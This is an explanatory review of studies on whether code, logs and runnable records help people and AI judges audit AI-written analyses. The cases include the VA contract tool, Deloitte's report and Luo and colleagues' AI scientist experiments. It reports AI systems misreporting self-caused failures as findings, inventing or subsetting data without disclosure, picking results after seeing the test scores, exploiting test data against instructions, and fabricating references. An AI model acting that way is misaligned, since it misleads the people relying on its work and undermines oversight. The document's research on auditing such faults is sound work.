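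A reviewer compared the 17 written summaries with the published paper. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had serious ones. One of the two was the report with the reversed result. The other stated that one drug was better at helping eyes reach 70 letters, but the published study found no drug effect on that outcome.

Wu and colleagues also found two problems in the published analysis. Several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model, and it didn't account for the link between two eyes of the same patient. None of the agent's original runs tested that assumption or accounted for the link between eyes. When the researchers later told the agent to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. Auditors can therefore ask for such checks in advance, but they have to know which ones to request.

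This is a small study of one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so its error rates are weak evidence about other agents. But the study is good evidence that serious errors can be visible in code and hard to see in the results. The reviewers had advantages that the ministry's official would lack. They knew the published answer, which showed them where to look, and the author of the original analysis confirmed their findings.

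### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks that its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), all six models fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

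According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an earlier round of testing in October used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each model's score was the share of items it met on a checklist for human work. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. These scores aren't accuracy rates for analytical claims, because the checklists covered many aspects of the work and some items were easier than others.

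*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one error that would matter to an auditor. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited each to so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

Re-running the experiment with the same limit would probably give a similar failure rate, so the finding would appear to hold up. An auditor who saw the settings and the empty answers could try a higher limit and find out what happened. A similar error at the ministry would be a system failing to match many people to the employment register and then reporting them as unemployed.

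The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Mitchener and colleagues found a similar pattern with Kosmos. The models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

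### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

These tests took place under controlled conditions. In 2025, outsiders had a rare chance to see the code and prompts behind an analysis that a government was already using.

An executive order that February gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool that used OpenAI models to pick out contracts the VA could cancel. He had no experience in health care or government, and finished the first version on his second day. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

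The US news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement. All of them considered the script flawed. An accompanying article by ProPublica goes through the prompts and identifies specific faults:

- **Missing text.** The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The experts pointed out that these pages contain little detail, and that OpenAI had models that could read more than 50 times as much.
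- **Wrong values.** The prompt asked the model to find each contract's value, although public databases already listed it. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.
- **Undefined terms.** The prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not explain how the VA works or define terms such as "core medical/benefits". The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices.
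- **Corrections in one direction.** When the prompt included clarifications about earlier mistakes, they all concerned contracts that the model had failed to flag. None addressed contracts that it had flagged wrongly.

In one case, the model wrote "not found" in every field for a contract and still marked it for cancellation. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The stated reason was a lack of evidence of direct clinical support.

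An auditor could find all these faults by reading the code, prompts, outputs and contracts, without running anything, and could find some from the outputs alone. The 1,100 contracts supposedly worth $34 million each would add up to about $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by value would notice the repeated figure. A VA employee who saw internet service on the list would also suspect a mistake. But without the code and prompt, the employee couldn't tell whether the model had misinterpreted the contract, received bad instructions or never received the relevant page.

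The case shows what experts can do with a record, but not how much the record helped, because ProPublica did not give a second group of experts the list of contracts alone. It also doesn't show that the tool caused any particular cancellation. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, but the VA said its staff reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, said VA staff later corrected the contract values, and said he would never recommend running his code and following its output.

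The record was also incomplete because it covered the tool's recommendations but not what officials did with them. VA staff told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. According to ProPublica, two senators later cited its reporting when they asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. To explain why the VA ended a contract, an auditor would need a record of the human review as well as the code.

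### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a review of the system used to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte would partially refund its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars (about $290,000) because the report contained apparent AI-generated errors. These included references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

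Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He didn't need Deloitte's code or logs, because anyone can look up a paper or search a judgment for a quotation. Some of the references looked precise. A media enquiry to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the errors listed one that cited page numbers for a 2021 book.

Deloitte replaced the report that autumn. In the new version, it disclosed the use of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it had not mentioned in the original, according to BusinessNow.mt. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The department published another corrected version in February 2026. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

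Re-running code would not have exposed the false references, because no calculation produced them. A log of the documents that the tools opened could have helped a little, by giving an auditor a reason to check any quotation from a judgment that the system had never opened. But a model can cite a real paper from memory, so a source's absence from the log isn't proof that it was invented.

A program that looks up references could have caught the nonexistent papers Deloitte cited, but someone still has to read a real paper to find out whether it supports the claim. For example, an expert refuted one of Kosmos's literature statements, which said that carnosine has "specialized roles" in cell membranes, including binding metals. The expert agreed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for the specialized role.

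### Faults that a runnable record would expose

The following table sorts the main faults by what an auditor would need to find them:

| Fault | Would re-running show it? | Would reading the code or log show it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed script, undisclosed second run (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, if the package contained the first script | Yes | None needed |
| 184 eyes missing (Wu and colleagues) | No | Yes, with a precise definition of who to include | Published count |
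| Injection count wrongly included (Wu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Analysis plan |
| Values mixed up between mice (Mitchener and colleagues) | No | Probably | New analysis of the data |
| Token limit too low (Hong and colleagues) | No | Yes | A run with a higher limit |
| Only the start of each contract read (ProPublica) | No | Yes | Full contracts |
| Contracts wrongly valued at $34 million (ProPublica) | Perhaps, if the model's answers varied | Yes, from the saved outputs | Public databases |
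| Small difference in fats over-interpreted (Mitchener and colleagues) | No | No | Subject knowledge |
| Invented papers and quotation (Deloitte) | No | Only a hint | Library or court records |

Simply re-running the code would reliably have revealed only the crashed script. To find most of the other coding faults, the auditor would have to compare the code with something else, such as the plan or a public database.

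These examples don't show how common each kind of fault is. ProPublica and Rudge examined outputs that already seemed suspect or controversial, and Wu and colleagues could find departures from a known answer more easily than other mistakes. But the Deloitte case suggests that a rule about code should also cover sources. If Deloitte had been required to save a copy of every paper and court judgment it cited, someone would have had to look for the ones that didn't exist.

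## Experiments on whether code and logs help a reviewer find faults

Luo and colleagues first looked for faults in work that AI systems had produced. They then measured how much a record helps a reviewer by having a language model review each piece of work with and without it. They base their call for mandatory logs and code on the result.

### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

An AI scientist is an agent system that carries out a research project from idea to finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source AI scientists for machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

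A language model may have seen any public dataset during training, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to build a program that predicts the labels. They received training data to fit the program, validation data to adjust it, and test data to measure its accuracy once at the end.

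The researchers looked for four faults:

- Poor benchmark choice means testing a method on datasets that are too easy or unrepresentative.
- Data leakage means letting the test data influence the program before the final test.
- Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success looks best.
- Selection after the fact means trying several versions and reporting the one that did best on the test data.

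In the benchmark-choice test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with random names. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

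To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures and altered the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the measure with better results, but their choices were rather arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, and usually reported both when the prompt listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

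Selection after the fact was a clearer problem. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 82.0% of the time before the swap and 31.5% of the time afterwards. It never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but did so 49.0% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's choices moved in the same direction, but less.

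To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the true rule would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test data. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the expected score in five of its 20 runs, and three of those runs scored 100%. The researchers found no leakage, but when they read the code they found that in these runs the system had often used only part of the data or generated its own dataset. The papers sometimes did not disclose this.

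Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. In one run it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In the other it invented a dataset, which it explained in its log as a way to work faster. It scored 66%, which a reader of the paper would have had no reason to question.

### The audit experiment

For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. They used a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each project had the fault and explain why. They gave the model the paper, the task description and a set of rules for detecting the fault in one setting, and added the logs and code in the other.

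| Fault | Detected: paper alone | Detected: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code | Accuracy: paper alone | Accuracy: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67.0% | 87.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 42.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% | 49.0% | 73.5% |
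| Selection after the fact | 32.0% | 67.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the judge did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most with data leakage, where the code shows which data the program trained on. They more than doubled detection of selection after the fact but did not reduce false alarms. The judge still flagged 42% of the projects with no benchmark problem, perhaps because whether a dataset is too easy is partly a matter of opinion.

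Luo and colleagues report that the improvement was significant for every fault, with p below 10⁻⁷. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in their table, which imply p-values of roughly 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for selection, before any correction for testing four faults. Chance is still unlikely to explain the improvements, but the evidence for those two faults is much weaker than they report.

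### How many of the flags would be right

Half the projects in the experiment were faulty. If faults are rarer than that in practice, more of the judge's flags will be wrong. Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 papers and 10% of them have the fault:

| | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged, out of 100 | 47 | 78 |
| Sound papers flagged, out of 900 | 399 | 270 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 22% |
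| Share of unflagged papers that are faulty | 10% | 3% |

When the auditor has only the paper, a flagged paper is about as likely to be faulty as any other, and 10% of all the papers are faulty. With logs and code, flags are correct about twice as often, but nearly four in five are still false. The logs and code are more useful for deciding which papers to leave alone, because only 3% of the papers that go unflagged have the fault.

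These figures are for one fault at a time. If the auditor ran all four checks on a paper with none of the faults, and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73, or about 77%, so someone would have to follow up most of the sound papers.

The 10% is only an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 15 papers written by The AI Scientist v2 and found that the method in the paper matched the code in only five. If two-thirds of papers had a fault and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 84% of its flags would be right.

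*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used AI auditors to search the records of 300 research runs by newer agents. The auditors found at least one violation of research integrity in 299 runs, and an average of 13.2 per run. The 14 types of violation include exaggerating a study's contribution, which may not affect its main result. With a definition this broad, flagging a run as containing a violation would nearly always be correct but of little use to an auditor, who would need to know which violations changed the conclusion.

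### Reasons to doubt the size of the improvement

Some of the gap between the two settings comes from how the researchers made the faulty cases. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to add the test data to the training data and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they left it as it was, it contained no sign of the fault, and a judge who saw only the paper could do no better than guess.

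A judge that reads only the paper can do much better when the mistake is in the paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. The study did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many sound passages.

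Luo and colleagues also told their judge which fault to look for. For selection after the fact, for example, they instructed it to check whether the test score was much higher than the training and validation scores. An auditor of a real report usually has no such hint. The published prompt for this fault mistakenly ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the judge received that version, its results for selection may partly be due to this mistake.

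Luo and colleagues write that logs helped with benchmark choice, metric misuse and selection, and that code helped further, especially with implementation mistakes. But they give no figures for either one alone, so an official writing a rule can't tell how many more faults reviewers would miss if it required only the code. They also used a single model from 2025, and no human auditors took part.

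### Separating the record from the instructions

A reviewer who is given a longer record usually gets different instructions too, and those may explain part of the improvement. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The study used 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, and compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, but its reply to the customer is the same as in the correct run.

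A judge model given only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi then varied the record and the instructions separately. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than matching correct runs. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points. Without the steps, the same instructions did not help the judge find these faults.

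There were also null results:

- When the fault was visible in the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference.
- The judge that checked every step still missed 41 of 50 replies containing an invented promise, although nothing in the steps supported it.
- A smaller model saw every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the correct ones.

These refund cases are much simpler than a data analysis, and Mohammadi tested only two models. But *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges for computer tasks, similarly warns against assuming that giving a judge more tools makes it more accurate.

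### Records that are hard to search or consistently false

Newer models can do far better than Luo and colleagues' judge when the record is well organized. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by their system and altered 25 to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to find the altered claims. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, and a score as low as 0.268 means the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the altered claims.

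The researchers were testing their own system, and the errors were mismatches between the report and the record, which are easier to find with the record. A mistake that the system had made in both places would not have counted. The auditors did worse on other systems' records, which were less well organized. In the files of an ordinary coding agent, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning. The warning was that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the files, but it was spread over several experiments.

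*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested what happens when the record itself is false. Each of 74 small packages contained a program, its run log, a file of results and a short report. Dong introduced a mismatch between the files in 49 of them. In the other 25, the log, the results and the report all gave the same wrong number.

A rule-based check that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 mismatches but none of the 25 consistent errors. A model that also read the program flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the correct answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered packages, though eight of those flags turned out to be for real mistakes in the test materials. Re-running the programs and comparing the output with the reports missed only four faults, all changes to numbers close to zero.

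This is good evidence for requiring code that runs, since false logs can agree with a false report. If an agent wrote "3.1" in every file of the ministry's package but its program calculated 1.3, a check of the files alone would miss the error, but running the program once would expose it. The model managed without running the programs only because they were short, and it could hardly work out an employment rate for 10,000 people this way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI judge that can run code. Its designers argue that leakage, wrong units and invented data are often detectable only by recalculating a number.

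False alarms were also a problem when a model had only the code. Dong asked a model to review short scientific programs, each meant for one step of a larger problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. When the prompt gave only the relevant step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. With a single reading of each program, they were 61.7% and 19.8%. If 10% of programs were faulty, about 26% of the flags from a single reading would be right, not much better than the 22% for Luo and colleagues' judge. The comparison is rough because some of the supposedly correct programs may have had real faults.

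### Error counts in agent logs

An auditor with little time might search a log for error messages instead of reading it all. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this would work. It publishes 558 traces of seven models working on scientific questions in areas such as drug discovery and genomics. Each step of a trace has nine fields, including the model's reasoning, the tool it used, any error and its stated confidence.

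Three leading models each attempted the same 124 tasks. Other models rated between 84% and 89% of these runs as successful, with no significant difference among the three. But Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08. About two-thirds of Claude's errors came from misusing tools, such as writing code that didn't run, while most of GPT-5.4's were mistakes in reasoning.

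Bansal and Balaji rightly conclude that traces show differences that can't be seen in the final answers. But the same result suggests that the number of errors in a log is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. One model made about 30 times as many errors as another and succeeded almost as often. An agent can often correct a failed command and carry on. A wrong analysis, like the line that removes the early leavers, may also produce no error messages.

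Bansal and Balaji also tried to predict which runs had succeeded from features such as the number of steps, tool calls, errors and revisions. None of their five methods beat the simple guess that every run succeeds, which was right 69.3% of the time. This null result probably rests on only 127 runs from an earlier round of judging, because 69.3% equals 88 out of 127 and doesn't match the 87.3% success rate among the 363 runs in the main analysis. The methods also relied on summary features, which left out what the agent wrote and whether its code was correct. Bansal and Balaji did not compare reviewers who had the traces with reviewers who didn't, so the dataset can't show whether reading a trace helps.

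### Faults that agents made on their own

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Siow and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 17 experienced AI researchers to mark the violations in 60 real runs, averaging nearly 800 steps each. Two AI agents then audited the same records. One searched each run section by section, and the other, based on a different model, checked the first agent's findings and looked for violations it had missed. Together they found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of their findings matched a marked violation. When Siow and colleagues replaced the checking model with a weaker one, the share of violations found fell by 28.9 percentage points.

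The same auditors found that newer agents had exploited the test data or the scoring program in 88% of the runs on one set of machine-learning competitions. Luo and colleagues had looked for this problem and not found it. Siow and colleagues had left the test files where the newer agents could open them, but told the agents not to use them.

The 87.1% is not directly comparable with the 22% in the calculation above, because it is the share of individual findings that were right, in runs that contained many violations, while the 22% is the share of flagged papers that were faulty. The study shows that AI auditors can find real faults in a full record. It had no auditors who saw only the final report, so it does not show how many faults they would have found without the full record.

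## Studies of people checking analyses written by AI

The reviewers in these experiments were mostly language models. Researchers have also watched people check AI-written analyses, but they usually gave everyone the code, so most of their studies can't show whether people would have missed more errors without it. A November 2026 paper does compare readers with and without code. The code made readers more doubtful of false claims, but on average they were still undecided rather than convinced that the claims were false.

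### How professional analysts checked an early tool

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 professionals at a large software company as they checked analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python code. Eight of the ten analyses contained mistakes, all made by the tool itself. Participants had a plain-language explanation, commented code, and data tables from each step that they could sort and filter. Each person checked one to four analyses while thinking aloud.

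Participants started 41 of the 52 checks by asking what procedure the AI had followed. Of the 31 times they had noticed a possible problem but not yet reached a verdict, they turned to the data 17 times to see whether the numbers made sense.

Some errors were much easier to see in the data than in the code. One analysis should have listed the five highest-rated Nivea products, but it left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men". A filter for "Nivea" looks reasonable in the code, but one participant found the error by seeing the other brand in the data tables.

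In two cases, the code helped reassure people about a wrong answer. One analysis should have counted how many different products customers had returned, but it counted units instead. A participant went through the original data by hand, used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected answer, and approved the result because it matched. Another participant doubted a table in which the AI had counted bookings instead of flights, but became more confident after comparing the explanation and code with the data. Both participants confirmed that the procedure produced the result, but didn't notice that it answered a different question.

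Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors participants caught, but their records of each check show that participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones. In some of the 28, participants may have suspected the wrong thing, and in some of the other 11, they may have recognized the error without a separate moment of noticing it, so 28 of 39 is only a rough guide to the detection rate.

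More than half of the participants were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. One participant with no Python experience worked out the steps they would have taken in SQL, a database language, and compared them with the AI's explanation and code comments. An official who knows what it means to filter or merge a table may therefore find a script useful even if she couldn't have written it.

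### Checking habits in everyday work

People seem to read code less often when, unlike Gu's participants, they haven't been told to look for mistakes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' descriptions of how they check AI-written code. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running it to see whether it finished without an error, which is a very weak check, as the early leavers show. Examining the output was mentioned by 22.5%, reading the code by 19.4%, and a set of tests by only 2.8%. Some of them may read code without mentioning it.

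Experts may also have good reasons to look beyond the code and explanations that come with an AI's analysis. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. The tool supplied its code and explanations, but all ten also inspected images. If software has drawn a boundary around each cell, for example, a biologist can lay the boundaries over the image and see whether they fit.

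Getting the right view took some effort. Four of the ten opened their data or results in a separate image viewer, and one of the ten needed 24 minutes to get a working view after a first attempt failed. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. The employment register is the ministry's nearest equivalent to the tissue image, so its official would probably need easy access to the individual records as well as the script.

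### Step lists, diagrams and visual logs

Other researchers have kept the code available but changed how the AI's work is presented. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat tool with two alternatives. One split the analysis into steps and listed the AI's assumptions beside the code for each. The other listed all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit any of these. In the ministry's case, the list might include "participants means people who finished the course", which the official could question without finding the line of code that implements it.

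All 18 participants were proficient in Python. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always got two things wrong, and participants had to find and fix both within 15 minutes.

*WaitGPT* (2024) tested a diagram that grows as the code runs. Each block represents an operation such as a filter or a merge, and small pictures of the tables show how their size changes. Twelve postgraduates used either this diagram, with the code available on request, or code with a comment explaining each step. They judged whether the AI's code was correct in ten tasks, six of which contained an error.

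In a third study, *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) turned the records of coding agents into a branching diagram. They gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. Each person answered half the questions from the diagram and half from the agent's ordinary text log.

| Study | Comparison | Errors | Time | Confidence or ease |
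|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Step-by-step list, or assumptions and plan, against chat | Participants declared a task finished with errors remaining 8, 10 and 13 times, out of 36 each | No significant difference | Both alternatives felt easier to check than chat |
| *WaitGPT* | Diagram against commented code | 24 against 21 correct judgements out of 36 on faulty code | 141 against 136 seconds per task | 10 of 12 felt more confident with the diagram |
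| Yan and colleagues | Visual log against text log | 95% against 76% of questions correct | 44 against 100 seconds per question | Not measured in this test |

In the first two studies, people's impressions improved more clearly than their performance. A real fall from 13 unnoticed failures to 8 would be useful, but the differences among the three tools could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.61). The study had so few participants that it could also easily have missed a real benefit. In the *WaitGPT* test, the whole net gain came from one task, in which the code had sorted values as text, putting 10 before 9. Five of six people succeeded at that task with the diagram, compared with two of six without it.

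The visual log had a much larger effect, on both accuracy and speed. But each question specified what to look for, as the example questions for PROV-AGENT did, so the result doesn't show that the log would help an auditor notice a problem unprompted. The records also came from coding sessions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to statistical work.

### Readers with and without code

Unlike these studies, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a group without access to code. Its two experiments each had 90 participants whose work involved data analysis. They read ten statements about visits to an online shop and rated each from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

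The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups of 30. The first group saw only the statements. The second also saw the Python code and its printed output. The third saw a panel with the steps and results behind the number, such as "filter by country", but no code.

In the first experiment all the statements were true, and the average ratings were 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the linked steps. This shows that code makes people more confident, but they might have been just as confident about false statements. The second experiment tested this by making four of the ten statements false:

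| Group | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Linked steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the statements couldn't tell the true ones from the false ones, and rated the false ones slightly higher. People who also saw the code rated true statements much higher than false ones. This is the best evidence here that showing people code improves their judgement. But a rating of 0.03 is almost exactly neutral, which could mean that most people were unsure, or that some spotted the errors while others believed the statements.

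The linked steps look better still, but the comparison is unfair because that group's interface marked each false claim in red and highlighted the figure that contradicted it. The software had in effect already done the audit, so the −2.17 mostly measures whether people believe a warning. For true statements, which had no warnings, the steps and the code did about equally well.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the code from the effect of seeing its output. Two of the false statements misreported a correct calculation. One said that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the figure was 1,844. A reader could catch that error from the printed output without understanding Python. The other two were false because the code lacked a filter, such as one for people aged 45 to 70, and a reader would have to notice from the code or output that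 it was missing. Law and colleagues averaged the results for both kinds of error. To isolate the effect of the code, they would have needed another group that saw only the output.

The studies measured only how accurate the statements seemed. Someone who doubts a figure may still act on it, or may not know how to correct it.

### Readers who cannot program

In the second experiment, 16 of the 30 people who received code had no coding experience or were beginners. The published averages don't show whether these 16 benefited as much as the other 14. If they did, they may have relied mostly on the printed output.

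A plain-language description doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of eight analyses by an open model, Llama 3.1, without the code. The researchers had checked each description against the code and corrected it where necessary, so any remaining flaws were in the approach. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

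Participants found a wide variety of real flaws, but they didn't find any one flaw consistently, and all ten missed some serious ones. Noticing many of these required no technical knowledge. For instance, when the AI looked for ways to increase sales, it considered only values the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had.

A second survey, of 18 people, tried two changes. One divided the description into numbered steps, and the other also listed two alternatives for each step. The clearest result came from a task in which the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000:

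- With ordinary paragraphs, 5 of 10 people noticed.
- With numbered steps, 8 of 9 noticed.
- With steps and alternatives, 4 of 9 noticed.

The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. On four other tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Each group had only nine people, so neither pattern is very reliable. An official might well notice a numbered step that reads "remove people who left the course early", because it is as simple as the price example. She would probably be less likely to notice a problem with how the comparison group was built.

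People with little experience may also not try to check the AI's work. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with ChatGPT. The novices rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 on average, but the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data, mostly questions about how ChatGPT had transformed or combined it.

### When checking is worth the effort

These results fit a theory about why people over-rely on AI systems, meaning that they accept wrong advice from them. Earlier experiments had found that explanations often didn't reduce over-reliance, which some researchers blamed on cognitive biases. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five studies testing this, 731 participants solved mazes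 for which a simulated AI suggested the way out. The difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to follow and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draws the stricter conclusion that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Even a clear and complete account of the AI's reasoning may not do that. Fok also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Mazes are unusual because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit.

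Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the 3.1 is badly wrong, and that acting on a wrong figure would waste 200 hours of work. Rebuilding the analysis from the register would take her 40 hours. Even if that were certain to reveal an error, it would save only 0.10 × 200 = 20 hours on average, so she accepts the figure without rebuilding the analysis. If she receives the code, and reading it takes three hours and reveals half of all serious errors, it would save 0.10 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 hours on average. That is more than the three hours she would spend, so she should read it. But if she can't read Python, she will find almost no errors by looking at the code.

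The theory also predicts that code should help people find wrong steps more than missing ones. A wrong step is visible in the code, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what the analysis needed, which is a large part of redoing it. The *WaitGPT* results are consistent with this. In the four tasks where the code lacked a step, such as removing duplicate records, people succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts with each display. In the two tasks where the code did something wrong, they succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts with the diagram and 7 of 12 with commented code. Virk and Liu also found that people flagged incorrect logic more often than omissions. The line that removes the early leavers would therefore be easier to catch than a failure to remove people whom the register lists twice.

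Kazemitabaar's participants said that the new displays made checking easier, but they didn't clearly check better or faster. Perhaps checking only felt easier, or the study was too small to detect an improvement. Virk and Liu's bonus did not prevent serious misses, although Vasconcelos found that money matters. They had no unpaid comparison group, so the bonus may have helped a little. People without the necessary skills may also be unable to do much better, however hard they try.

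People's preferences may be a poor guide to which display works. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that reduced over-reliance by making people think more carefully before accepting an AI's advice. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. A ministry that chose an audit tool from a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with one that auditors like using but that helps them find few errors.

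### Trust in code that nobody reads

Developers sometimes offer runnable records to build trust. *Explainability & Trust*, a page about a system that writes reports from data, describes packaging every AI-generated finding as an interactive notebook for this purpose. But if people trust a report more because it comes with a notebook they never open, the notebook could make them less careful.

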